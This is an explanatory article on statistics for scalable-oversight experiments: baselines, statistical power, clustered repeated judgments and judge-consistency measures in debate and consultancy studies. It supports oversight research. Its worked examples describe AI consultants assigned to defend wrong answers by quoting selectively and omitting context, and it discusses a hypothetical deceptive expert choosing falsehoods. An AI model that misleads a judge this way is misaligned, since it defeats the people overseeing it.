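# Statistical Power and Judge Reliability in Small Scalable Oversight Experiments

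## What debate and consultancy experiments measure, and why their results vary

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system on work that the supervisor cannot check alone. Developers train AI assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and the ratings help only if the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of long reports on scientific experimentation, where a rater who does not understand the science will reward reports that merely sound right. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate to address this problem. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than either picks the winner. The proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one successfully.

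Debate and consultancy experiments measure judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer, and compare it across protocols. A protocol is a fixed procedure by which the judge gets help before choosing. The protocol effect is the difference in expected accuracy between two protocols, in percentage points. Published effects differ in size and sometimes in direction, partly because the tasks and models differ and perhaps partly by chance.

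### One question under three protocols

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) includes a debate about a science-fiction story that the judge has never read. The question asks who Teena is and what she does in the first two chapters. In both candidate answers, she is Eddie's friend and neighbour and goes on a hike with him. In answer A, they look for radioactive ore, find none and eat lunch, while in answer B, Eddie spends the hike teaching her about isotopes.

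In the debate, two copies of a language model, both with access to the story, each defended one answer over three rounds. The debater for B quoted Eddie's explanation of what happens inside a uranium pile. Software marks every quotation that matches the story word for word, so the judge could see that this one was genuine. The debater for A replied that Eddie gives this explanation at dinner, after the hike, and quoted the lines about searching all morning and eating sandwiches. The human judge chose A, the correct answer, with 85% confidence, so the item counts as a success for debate.

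In a consultancy on the same question, the judge would hear from one expert, the consultant, whom the experimenters assign to argue for A or for B. A consultant assigned B could use the same genuine quotation and omit that the conversation took place at the dinner table. The judge can question the consultant between rounds, but would have to think to ask where the conversation took place, which is hard without having read the story. In another transcript from Khan and colleagues, a consultant argued that nobody in town knows a man called Haron Gorka because he uses a false name. It quoted the baffled townspeople and omitted the passages that show he is a visitor from another star. After two rounds of questions, the judge favoured the false-name answer with 55% confidence, so the item counts as a failure.

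Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced consultancy as a worst case of training on human ratings, with a single unreliable expert and nobody to contradict it. Their consultant had a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. For their model judges, Khan and colleagues instead ran each question with the consultant defending the correct answer and again with it defending the wrong one, then averaged the results. Under both designs, a judge who always believes the consultant has an expected accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing at random. In a variant called open consultancy, the consultant chooses its own answer, so a judge who always believes it is as accurate as the consultant. Results from open consultancy are therefore not comparable with results from the version where the answer is assigned.

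In direct question answering, the judge gets only the question and the two answers. A judge who has not read about Teena is effectively guessing. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used language models as judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* and told them to finish with the word "Answer" and the number 1 or 2. A program can then compare the number with the answer key and record a success or a failure.

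Extracting a verdict from the judge's reply can also add errors. In the debate runs of *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), when a reply was unreadable, the code recorded a vote for A in the first round and repeated the previous verdict in later rounds. The experimenters did not keep the raw replies, so nobody can count these substitutions without running the experiment again.

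### Why experimenters keep the judge ignorant

Experimenters choose questions with known answers so that they can score the judge. They also put the judge at a disadvantage, because they would learn nothing about the protocol from a judge who could answer unaided. Judge accuracy on these questions stands in for accuracy on the questions that matter, which have no answer key.

Experiments can create the disadvantage by hiding a text from the judge. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both did this with QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset introduced in *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). Its stories and articles average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Writers read a whole passage and composed questions with four possible answers. Other readers then answered the questions, some with unlimited time and some with 45 seconds to search the text. A majority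 vote of the writer and the untimed readers determined the correct answer. Of the 6,737 questions, 3,360 form a hard subset that most of the timed readers got wrong.

The debate experiments use only the science-fiction stories from this hard subset and reduce the four options to the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. Because the stories are invented, general knowledge helps little. The judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55% in 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran.

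The other design pairs a stronger model with a weaker judge and lets both see all the material. Kenton and colleagues did this for mathematics, logic and general knowledge, alongside tasks with a text hidden from the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific developments, with lay people and weaker models as judges.

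Letting the judge see the same material as the debaters is closer to the concern about advanced AI, whose advantage will not come from having read a text that the judge hasn't. Hiding the text partly tests whether debaters can find the right passage, a limitation that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also raises. But a judge who sees everything can answer from its own knowledge, which leaves less room for improvement. In one of the settings that Carro and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2 was already right about 85% of the time before it read a debate, so no protocol could have added more than about 15 points, and small effects are harder to distinguish from chance.

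### Five sources of variation

A second team repeating one of these experiments would get different accuracy figures, and the differences can come from any of five sources.

1. Which items the experimenters drew. An item is one question with its candidate answers, and any study uses a sample of the items it might have used. Khan and colleagues had 47 in their main test with human judges, and Kenton and colleagues drew 128 for each task. Another 47 would have included more hard questions, or fewer. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this data noise.

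2. Which transcript the models generated. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a second debate on the same item will contain different arguments and quotations. This matters because debates often turn on one line of the story. When human judges got a debate wrong, Khan and colleagues found poor choice of quotations by the correct debater in 67% of cases. In one such debate, about what a man named Paul is doing in Tangier, the correct debater kept repeating a quotation that did not show who was speaking, and the judge chose the wrong answer with 55% confidence. A fresh transcript might have included the line that settled it.

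3. Which verdict the judge sampled. A model judge can read the same transcript twice under the same settings and decide differently; the term for this is judge stochasticity. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge debates several times, with a fairly high setting for randomness, and took the majority verdict. Accuracy rose by about four points, which could not have happened if the judge had always repeated itself. People presumably waver too, but they remember what they decided the first time, so the wavering is much harder to measure.

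4. Which judge the experimenters used. The two best judges of Michael and colleagues made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they judged between them, while the average over all judges was 84%. Models differ as well. Carro and colleagues found that reading debates made GPT-5.2 more accurate and Claude Sonnet 4, if anything, less so.

5. The order and wording of the prompt. Many model judges favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. Khan and colleagues therefore showed their model judges each debate in both orders, and the experimenters behind *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) randomised the order of two consultants' arguments. Wording can matter as much. With one pair of models, Elasky and colleagues measured a gain of 14.0 points from debate over open consultancy under their main prompt and 7.3 points under a simpler one, on a score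 that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers.

Chance differences between items, transcripts and verdicts tend to average out as a study collects more of each. If a study uses only one judge model and one prompt, however, any quirk of either carries over to every item, and adding more questions does not remove it. The result holds for that judge and that wording, and a reader can only guess how far it extends.

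### Two runs of one study

An invented example shows the effect of chance alone. Suppose that a judge, averaged over every question and transcript that might have come up, is right 75% of the time after a debate and 70% of the time after a consultancy, so the true protocol effect is 5 percentage points in favour of debate. A team draws 50 items for debate and 50 different items for consultancy, then generates one transcript and records one verdict per item. A second team does the same with new items.

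| | Correct after debate | Correct after consultancy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 39 of 50 (78%) | 34 of 50 (68%) | +10 points |
| Second run | 36 of 50 (72%) | 38 of 50 (76%) | −4 points |

The first team reports that debate works, and the second reports that consultancy is slightly better. Neither team made a mistake. With these numbers, consultancy would come out ahead in about one run in four.

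The *standard error* measures the size of such swings. It is roughly how far chance typically moves a result from its long-run average. For an accuracy *p* on *n* unrelated items, with one verdict on each, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives 6.1 points for debate in the example and 6.5 for consultancy. The difference between the two accuracies has a larger standard error, 8.9 points, because both accuracies are uncertain. This is well above the 5-point effect that the teams are looking for. Wang gives a similar example in which one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. The second is not reliably better, since chance in the choice of questions typically moves a single score by about five.

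The usual 95% *confidence interval* extends about two standard errors on either side of the result, and intervals built this way contain the true value in about 95% of runs. The first run's interval goes from −7 to +27 points and the second's from −21 to +13. Both contain zero and the true effect of 5, so the two teams' results are compatible even though their headlines would contradict each other.

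The *p-value* is the probability that chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the two protocols were equally good. It is about 26% for the first run (p = 0.26) and about 65% for the second. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the protocols are equally good, but it can't be that because its calculation assumes they are.

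Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. A significant result is a false positive if there is no real effect, and the *false positive rate* is the share of studies with no real effect that report a significant result. The 0.05 threshold is meant to hold that rate at 5%.

*Statistical power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if that effect is real. Low power makes the opposite error, missing a real effect, more likely. Researchers commonly plan for 80% power. In the invented study, the power to detect the 5-point effect is about 9%, so more than nine runs in ten would find no statistically significant effect. A reader could easily mistake that result for evidence that debate does not help.

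The rare runs that reached significance would also overstate the true effect more than threefold, because with 50 items for each protocol, a difference has to reach about 18 points before p drops below 0.05.

Larger samples would help, but suitable questions can be scarce. Khan and colleagues had 200 questions for all their experiments with human judges after removing unsuitable ones and allowing each story to appear only once. With a model judge, a team can also collect repeated judgments of the same transcripts. Averaging these reduces noise from the judge's inconsistency, but it doesn't correct for an unlucky draw of questions or a badly argued debate. Researchers planning such an experiment therefore have to work out how many questions and repeated judgments they need to distinguish a protocol effect from this variation.

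## Deciding which comparison to test and what counts as one observation

The number of questions a study needs depends on which protocols it compares, how widely the result is meant to hold, and the smallest effect worth detecting. Planners have to settle these points before calculating that number. The choice of baseline, the protocol that debate has to beat, most affects what a positive result means.

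### Choosing the baseline

Most debate papers use a form of consultancy in which the consultant is assigned an answer to argue for, and that answer is wrong half the time. Suppose a judge believes 90% of the correct consultants and 80% of the wrong ones. The judge's accuracy is 90% in the first case and 20% in the second, which averages to 55%. If the same judge scores 60% both with no help and after a debate, debate beats consultancy by 5 points only because consultancy made the judge less accurate.

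Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason, and say that a clear gain over direct question answering would be stronger evidence for debate. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that the usual result amounts to finding that judges do better when they hear both sides than when they hear only one side, which is wrong half the time.

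Beating direct question answering shows that the judge gained something from the protocol, but what it gained depends on the task. When the experimenters hide a text from the judge, almost any genuine quotation from it will help the judge do better than guessing alone. Kenton and colleagues therefore added a condition in which the judge reads the whole article, to show how much of the available information a debate conveys. Direct answering is a much harder baseline to beat when the judge sees everything from the start.

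Open consultancy, where the consultant picks its own side, is closer to how people use AI. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in something like a consultancy, and in ordinary use nobody assigns the model a side. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed it as the standard baseline for debate research. In his version, developers train the expert to choose and defend whichever answer the judge will find most convincing, then adopt the expert's choice. If the truth is easier to defend than the falsehood, even a deceptive expert will learn to pick the truth.

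Debate researchers replying to Roger objected to that condition. A non-expert might accept a plausible proof that √3 is rational and, on another day, a plausible proof that it is irrational. In a debate the judge must choose between the two proofs, but in a consultancy both can succeed, so a deceptive expert who is free to choose would pick the falsehood every time. Another reply was that the fair comparison for open consultancy is open debate, in which one debater also chooses its side.

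Experimenters have mostly used the name for a simpler setup without training. Kenton and colleagues kept the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one the consultant model gave when asked directly. Their consultant was right on 84% of the questions without a hidden article. A judge who always believed it would score 84% on those questions, which makes this a demanding baseline but a poor test of oversight, because the errors oversight is meant to catch are rare. A consultant with that accuracy would be wrong on about 20 of 128 questions, and the study's power to show that judges catch errors would depend on those 20. Assigning the consultant the wrong answer in half the consultancies avoids this problem.

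*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) gave each of 192 participants four questions, chosen so that a language model's own answer was correct on exactly three. After talking to the model, participants were right 71% of the time, less than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its original answers. Any study where the expert chooses its side should report this deference score next to the judge's accuracy.

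### The agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues would replace judge accuracy altogether. Their *agent score difference* compares how persuasive an expert is when it argues for the truth with how persuasive it is when it argues for a falsehood:

ASD = log *p*<sub>T</sub> − log *p*<sub>F</sub>

*p*<sub>T</sub> is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after the expert has argued for it, and *p*<sub>F</sub> is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after the expert has argued for that instead. If *p*<sub>T</sub> is 0.8 and *p*<sub>F</sub> is 0.6, the score is 0.29. A positive score means that the expert does better by arguing for the true answer. In a debate where both sides speak at once, the judge reads the same transcript whichever expert is being scored, so *p*<sub>F</sub> is 1 − *p*<sub>T</sub> and the score depends only on *p*<sub>T</sub>. In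 consultancy, the two probabilities come from separate conversations, so both can be high.

The agent score difference needs no assumption about how often a consultant will lie. It also exposes a protocol that provides no oversight, in which the expert picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct side on over 90% of a sample of maths problems, so this protocol would be very accurate, but its agent score difference is zero.

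The team tried the score on 100 school maths problems with one judge model, GPT-4o-mini. For numerical reasons, they used squared errors instead of logarithms. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, direct answering 1.24, and consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37. Their printed formula for this version simplifies to 2(*p*<sub>T</sub> − *p*<sub>F</sub>). That equals 4*a* − 2, where *a* is the judge's average probability on the correct answer when the consultant defends each side once. This version therefore ranks protocols in the same order as that average, and debate's lead over direct answering is 3 to 5 percentage points of probability, depending on the form of debate. The paper does not make this conversion. The logarithmic version can rank the protocols differently.

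A planner does not have to choose between these measures at the start. If the planner runs every consultancy once for each answer and publishes the two sets of results separately, readers can compute the 50/50 average, the agent score difference and the result of an untrained open consultancy from the same data.

### Deciding how far the claim extends

The *fixed-effect fallacy* is generalising from a few particular words, questions or prompts as if any others would have given the same result. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) explains it with an example from 1964. Suppose people spell nouns and verbs equally well. A researcher picks a few of each at random, tests a large group and finds that people do significantly better on the nouns. A colleague picks other words and finds that people do significantly better on the verbs. Each result will hold up with new participants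 as long as the words stay the same, because the first researcher happened to draw easy nouns and the second happened to draw easy verbs.

A factor is *random* if the study's examples of it stand for a larger set that the claim covers, and *fixed* if the claim covers only those examples. The same data can support either treatment. A team that only wants to say "debate helped on these 50 questions" can treat its questions as fixed, and enough fresh transcripts and repeated judgments would then settle the matter. To say "debate helps on questions like these", the team has to treat them as random, and uncertainty from the draw of questions will remain however many times the judge votes. Almost everyone wants to make this broader claim, so Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from an imaginary, much larger population.

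Researchers usually keep the prompt fixed without having decided to. Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4 how many times "mango" appears in a list of 15 fruits. GPT-4 was right in 61.2% of 500 trials when the question came before the list and in 88.6% when the list came first. The usual margin of error for 500 trials is about 4 points, and it covers only variation from the choice of lists.

The problem is worse for judges, because many studies have only one. If the protocol effect varies between judges with variance *σ*², then an average over *J* judges estimates the effect for judges in general with a variance of at least *σ*²/*J*. With one judge, this minimum is *σ*² however many questions the judge answers, and the study provides no way to estimate *σ*².

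The effect of debate can vary widely between judges. Carro and colleagues asked five proprietary models for an answer before and after reading each debate. Accuracy rose by 5.6 points for GPT-5.2 and 3.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, and fell by 0.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.5 for GPT-4o and 6.3 for Claude Sonnet 4. Somebody who had tested only GPT-5.2 would have reported that debate works. The paper gives no average over judges, but the mean change is 0.1 points and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the standard error is 4.5/√5, or 2.0. With only five judges, the 95% interval extends 2.8 standard errors either way, from about −6 to +6 points. Part of the spread between models is chance within each model's own result, and the five models are not a random sample of judges.

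The baseline can also change with the judge. When Elasky and colleagues gave their existing transcripts to a stronger judge, the gain from debate over open consultancy fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points. Scores after debate hardly changed, while scores after consultancy rose by 11 points, because the stronger judge could assess the proposed answer by itself. Reusing the transcripts was the right way to test the judge's effect, since any change had to come from the judge. A study that makes a claim about debates in general needs new transcripts, because results also vary with the transcripts.

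The tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows how this choice changes the reported figures, using invented data in which three models rate 120 pieces of writing under four prompts. A coefficient for how dependably the averaged ratings rank the pieces is 0.93 if the three models stand for capable models in general. It is 0.98 if they are the only models of interest (treated as "fixed"), because their disagreements then no longer count as error. Kishore accepts both figures but wants authors to state which claim they are making. With one to three judge models, the honest course is usually to treat them as fixed and name them in the headline result.

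Treating a factor as random also requires enough data to estimate its variation. Recchia and colleagues planned to treat both participants and questions as random. With four answers per person and an average of four for each of 192 questions, some of the planned models failed to converge or gave degenerate fits. They also reported simpler models without those random effects, which support a narrower claim than planned.

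### Setting the smallest effect worth detecting

A study needs far more observations to detect a 2-point effect than a 20-point effect, so the planner needs a reason to choose which effect size to target. The best reasons come from the decision the result will inform. Suppose a company uses a judge to check model outputs, adding a debate costs an extra $0.50 per output, and each wrong verdict costs $10 to fix. Debate pays for itself if it prevents at least one wrong verdict in every 20 outputs, since 0.50/10 is 5%. The *smallest effect of interest* is then 5 percentage points. If each wrong verdict cost $50 to fix, it would be 1 point.

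Different errors may also deserve different weights. Elasky and colleagues argue that endorsing a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one when the verdicts serve as training rewards, because the model learns that flawed reasoning is acceptable. A team that plans to train on its verdicts might therefore set its threshold on wrong endorsements alone.

The effect found in a small pilot is a poor basis for choosing the sample size. In the invented example with 50 items per protocol, a true effect of 5 points appeared as +10 in one run and −4 in the other. The required number of items is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a team planning for 10 points would collect about a quarter of the items it needs to detect 5, and a team that saw −4 might give up. A pilot is useful for finding broken prompts and estimating how much verdicts vary, but it can't establish how large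 an effect must be to matter.

Conventional effect-size labels are no better. Carro and colleagues planned their human experiment around a "medium" effect, Cohen's *f* of 0.25, for the interaction between protocol and prior belief. In a plain comparison of two groups who are right about half the time, the same *f* corresponds to a gap of 25 percentage points, but the gain from debate they later found was 16 points.

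A stated threshold also makes null results easier to interpret. Elasky and colleagues measured a gain of 1.4 points from debate for one pair of models, with an interval from −0.9 to +3.7. That is good evidence against a 5-point benefit, but a 3-point benefit is still quite possible.

### Why repeated judgments are not new observations

Suppose a team has 50 items with one transcript each, and the judge reads each transcript five times, giving 250 verdicts. If the team uses *n* = 250 in the standard error formula, the result will look far more precise than it is, because five verdicts on one transcript largely repeat the same information. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers this way, and *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, includes a correction for it.

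The size of the error follows from a short calculation. Let each verdict have variance *σ*². Let *ρ* (rho) be the correlation between two verdicts on the same item, and assume that verdicts on different items are unrelated. The sum of *m* verdicts on one item has *m* variance terms, each equal to *σ*², and *m*(*m* − 1) covariance terms, each equal to *ρσ*². Dividing by *m*² gives the variance of the item's average:

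[*mσ*² + *m*(*m* − 1)*ρσ*²] / *m*² = (*σ*²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

Averaging over *n* items divides this by *n*. If all *nm* verdicts were independent, the variance would be *σ*²/(*nm*), so the true variance is larger by the factor

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Dividing the number of judgments by the design effect gives the number of independent judgments that would be equally informative. With *m* = 5 and *ρ* = 0.4, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6, so 250 judgments are as informative as 250/2.6, or about 96, independent ones.

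| Judgments per item | Total judgments on 50 items | Worth, if *ρ* = 0.4 | Worth, if *ρ* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 71 | 56 |
| 5 | 250 | 96 | 60 |
| 10 | 500 | 109 | 61 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 116 | 62 |

However many judgments the team collects, they provide no more information than *n*/*ρ* independent judgments, which is 125 in the third column and 62.5 in the fourth. If a judge always gives the same verdict when it repeats an item, *ρ* = 1 and the repeats add no information.

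At 70% accuracy, the standard error is 6.5 points with one judgment per item and 4.7 with five. A team that ignored the correlation between judgments of the same item would report 2.9 for the five-judgment design. If it compared two protocols this way on separate sets of items, about 22% of studies with no real effect would find a significant difference, instead of the intended 5%.

Miller's example is the special case in which the judge's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items. In that case, *ρ* is one third, and repetition can remove at most two thirds of the variance.

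The formula applies to any cluster of *m* related observations, such as several questions about one story or several verdicts by one person. Miller reports that for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the standard error that allows for shared passages was 3.05 times the simple one. Squaring that gives a design effect of about 9.3, so the 9,622 questions carry roughly as much information as 1,000 unrelated ones.

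Carro and colleagues report more than 75,000 decisions by model judges and treat the decision as their unit of analysis, but all the decisions concern 100 subtopics within 10 topics. They used clustered tests for panels of judges but describe none for single judges, although each subtopic had two debates, one for each order of the arguments. The p-value for GPT-5.2 is 0.044, so even a small increase after correcting for clustering would put it above 0.05.

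The simplest remedy is to reduce each item to one number before testing. In an experiment on simulated patent examiners, *The Patent Lottery* (2026) calculates the fraction of favourable decisions on each of 50 shared cases and compares those fractions, so the sample size is 50. Elasky and colleagues also treat each task as one observation. Clustered tests serve the same purpose when the groups are uneven or nested.

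### What to write down in advance

Every choice so far is easier to get right before the results are in. *Preregistration* means posting a dated plan where others can check it.

The plan should name one primary comparison, including the baseline, the judge, the measure and the smallest effect of interest. Elasky and colleagues report about 30 comparisons. If none of 30 effects were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. To address this, they separate five main comparisons from the rest, and their three positive results remain significant after correction for five tests. A dated plan would also show that those five were the main ones from the start.

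Exclusions need a rule because each one gives researchers a chance to influence the result. Under their registered rules, Recchia and colleagues dropped anyone who averaged under two minutes per question or failed more than three comprehension checks, and recruited replacements up to the planned number. They later found logical errors in the registered analysis, corrected them and listed the changes. With model judges, the usual exclusions are unreadable verdicts and transcripts that exceed a length limit. A longer protocol may fail in these ways more often on harder items, so dropping those items from its results alone would make it look better than it is. Elasky and colleagues kept only the questions that had valid results under every protocol.

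The stopping rule determines when data collection ends. Because new judgments from a model cost little, a team can easily run another 50 items whenever p is 0.08. A team that tests after each of five equal batches and stops at the first p below 0.05 has a false positive rate of about 14%. It can avoid this by fixing the number of items beforehand, or by scheduling the interim tests and using a stricter threshold for each.

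## Measuring how consistently a judge decides

The value of repeated judgments depends on *ρ*, the correlation between two verdicts on the same item, which varies considerably between judges. A team can estimate *ρ* in a pilot by having the judge evaluate the same transcripts many times. The pilot also provides the consistency measures that papers usually report, such as flip rates and reliability coefficients, which are simple to compute but can easily be misread.

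### Running a pilot

A workable pilot uses 20 randomly chosen items, with one debate and one consultancy on each, and has the judge read each of the 40 transcripts ten times, for a total of 400 calls. The items have to be random because judges give inconsistent answers mostly on close cases, so a pilot made of interesting debates would make the judge look less consistent than it will be in the experiment. The model version, prompt, answer order and sampling settings stay fixed throughout. Each judgment starts in a fresh conversation so that the judge can't see its earlier decisions.

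For every call, the team records the letter the judge chose and, in a separate column, whether it was correct. Without the letters, a judge that always answers A would look like one that finds half the items easy and the other half impossible. Unreadable replies need their own value, because a program that counted them as votes for A would make the judge look more consistent than it is. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies did not follow the required format when it was asked for free-text verdicts.

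Cached replies can also make a judge look more consistent than it is. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) sent repeated requests through a service that stored each reply and returned it when the same request came in again. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were byte-for-byte identical, so the judges appeared to have no randomness. Anand caught the problem because the logs included an identifier for every response. A pilot should log these identifiers too and turn caching off.

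### Four measures on one set of verdicts

The table shows invented verdicts from a small pilot in which a judge read six transcripts five times each.

| Transcript | Correct answer | Verdicts in runs 1 to 5 | Times correct | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A, A, A, A, A | 5 | 0% |
| 2 | B | B, B, B, B, B | 5 | 0% |
| 3 | A | A, B, A, A, A | 4 | 20% |
| 4 | B | A, A, A, A, A | 0 | 0% |
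| 5 | B | B, A, B, B, A | 3 | 40% |
| 6 | A | B, B, A, B, B | 1 | 20% |

The *flip rate* is the share of verdicts on a transcript that differ from the most common one. If the judge chose A *n*<sub>A</sub> times and B *n*<sub>B</sub> times in *K* judgments, then

flip rate = 1 − max(*n*<sub>A</sub>, *n*<sub>B</sub>) / *K*

The average flip rate in the table is 13%. Flip rates suit binary verdicts and show which transcripts the judge decides inconsistently. The probability that a rerun changes the verdict is a different quantity, estimated by comparing pairs of verdicts on the same transcript. Five verdicts form ten pairs, and 14 of the 60 pairs in the table disagree, which is 23%. Papers use "flip rate" for both quantities, so readers have to check which one a paper reports.

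The flip rate also depends on the number of judgments. On a transcript where the judge is equally likely to give either verdict, the true rate is 50%, but the average observed rate is 31% with five judgments, 38% with ten and 44% with fifty. The observed rate is too low because whichever verdict happens to be ahead counts as the judge's usual one. The share of disagreeing pairs does not have this bias.

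*Cohen's kappa* compares two sets of verdicts, from two runs or two judges, and corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

*κ* = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

*p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if the two sets were unrelated but kept their proportions of A and B. Runs 1 and 2 in the table agree on four of six transcripts, so *p*<sub>o</sub> is 0.67. Each chose A three times, so *p*<sub>e</sub> is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

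*Krippendorff's alpha* handles any number of runs or judges and tolerates missing verdicts:

*α* = 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub> / *D*<sub>e</sub>

For binary verdicts, *D*<sub>o</sub> is the share of verdict pairs on the same transcript that disagree, here 14/60 or 0.233. *D*<sub>e</sub> is the share that disagree among all pairs, whichever transcripts they come from. With 17 verdicts for A and 13 for B, 17 × 13 = 221 of the 435 pairs disagree, so *D*<sub>e</sub> is 0.508. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.233/0.508 = 0.54. For ordered scores, alpha can give more weight to a disagreement between 2 and 5 than to one between 2 and 3.

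The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of the variance that comes from differences between transcripts:

ICC = *σ*²<sub>between</sub> / (*σ*²<sub>between</sub> + *σ*²<sub>within</sub>)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores and probabilities, and also works on verdicts scored 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The usual estimate is (*M*<sub>B</sub> − *M*<sub>W</sub>) / (*M*<sub>B</sub> + (*K* − 1)*M*<sub>W</sub>), where *M*<sub>B</sub> and *M*<sub>W</sub> are the mean squares between and within transcripts from an analysis of variance. When the verdicts in the table are scored for correctness, these are 0.88 and 0.117, which gives an ICC of 0.57. Alpha computed on correctness is 0.53, and the two converge as the number of transcripts grows. If several judges read every transcript, a two-way version called ICC(2,1) also counts differences in strictness between judges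 as error.

With one transcript per item, the ICC of correctness is the *ρ* in the design effect. When the ICC is 0.57, five judgments on each of 50 items give as much information as 76 independent judgments. *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (2023) quotes common labels for the ICC: poor below 0.5, moderate up to 0.75, good up to 0.9 and excellent above that. These labels help little in planning an experiment, because the ICC depends on the transcripts as much as on the judge.

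### High agreement with a low kappa

Suppose that a judge reads 100 transcripts twice and chooses A 95 times in each run.

| | Second run: A | Second run: B |
|---|---|---|
| First run: A | 91 | 4 |
| First run: B | 4 | 1 |

The runs agree on 92 transcripts. But two unrelated runs with these proportions would agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), so kappa is (0.92 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) use the same proportions to show that 90% agreement can be slightly worse than chance.

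The low kappa reflects a real inconsistency in the judge's B verdicts. Of the five transcripts on which the judge chose B in the first run, it chose B again on only one. If B means the judge caught a consultant defending a wrong answer, those catches are not repeatable. But 0.16 is misleading as a description of the judge's verdicts overall.

The kappa that the team reports can depend on how it codes the verdicts. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time in both runs, and the runs again agree on 92 of 100 transcripts. If the team codes each verdict as right or wrong, kappa is 0.16. If the team codes the same verdicts by letter, and the correct answer is A on half the transcripts, each letter comes up about half the time, so chance agreement drops to 50% and kappa is 0.84. In consultancy, a judge that accepts nearly everything will have a low kappa when the team codes verdicts as "accept"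 and "reject".

The same effect appears in real data from *Remembered as Brief* (2026), where two current judge models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.8 Flash, graded the same answers. They agreed on 82% of decisions about whether a piece of information was present, with a kappa of 0.63. They agreed on 81% of decisions about whether to raise a "disclosure flag", but kappa was only 0.25. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives about 51% for the first decision and 75% for the second.

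Some researchers therefore add Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.91 for the table above. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) reports raw agreement, kappa and AC1 for three verdicts on each criterion. In its medical data they are 94.6%, 0.88 and 0.90, so the choice between kappa and AC1 hardly matters there. Readers can calculate both coefficients if a paper reports the raw agreement and the share of each verdict.

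Chance correction does not always explain the whole gap between raw agreement and kappa. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 judge models with human preferences on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations with chatbots. Kappa was 34 to 41 points below raw agreement for every model, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement among three equally common labels. With three such labels, chance agreement would be one third, so their best judge's 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.77, but they report 0.51. Much of this difference is probably due to their raw figure leaving out the comparisons that people called ties.

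### What repeated judging has found

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) repeated judgments more often than most studies do. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, compared two responses on each of 29 tasks 50 times. The mean flip rate across both judges was 13.6%, but the medians were only 4% and 6%. The judges never changed their verdict on about a third of the tasks, while each judge had a flip rate above 20% on eight tasks. The flip rate on one task reached 56%, which is possible only because the judges could also declare a tie.

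Yagubyan concludes that about one in seven verdicts would change on a rerun. But with a mean flip rate of 13.6%, between 13.6% and 23.5% of verdicts could change between two runs, even without ties, depending on how unevenly the flips are spread over the tasks. The design probably raised the flip rate, because Yagubyan deliberately chose responses of similar quality and randomised which came first on each trial, so some flips may be reactions to the order. Separate tests showed that temperature and prompt wording also matter.

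In another part of the experiment, the judges scored each response from 1 to 10, again 50 times. The ICC of these scores was 0.575 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.774 for GPT-4.1-mini. These values do not directly measure the consistency of binary verdicts.
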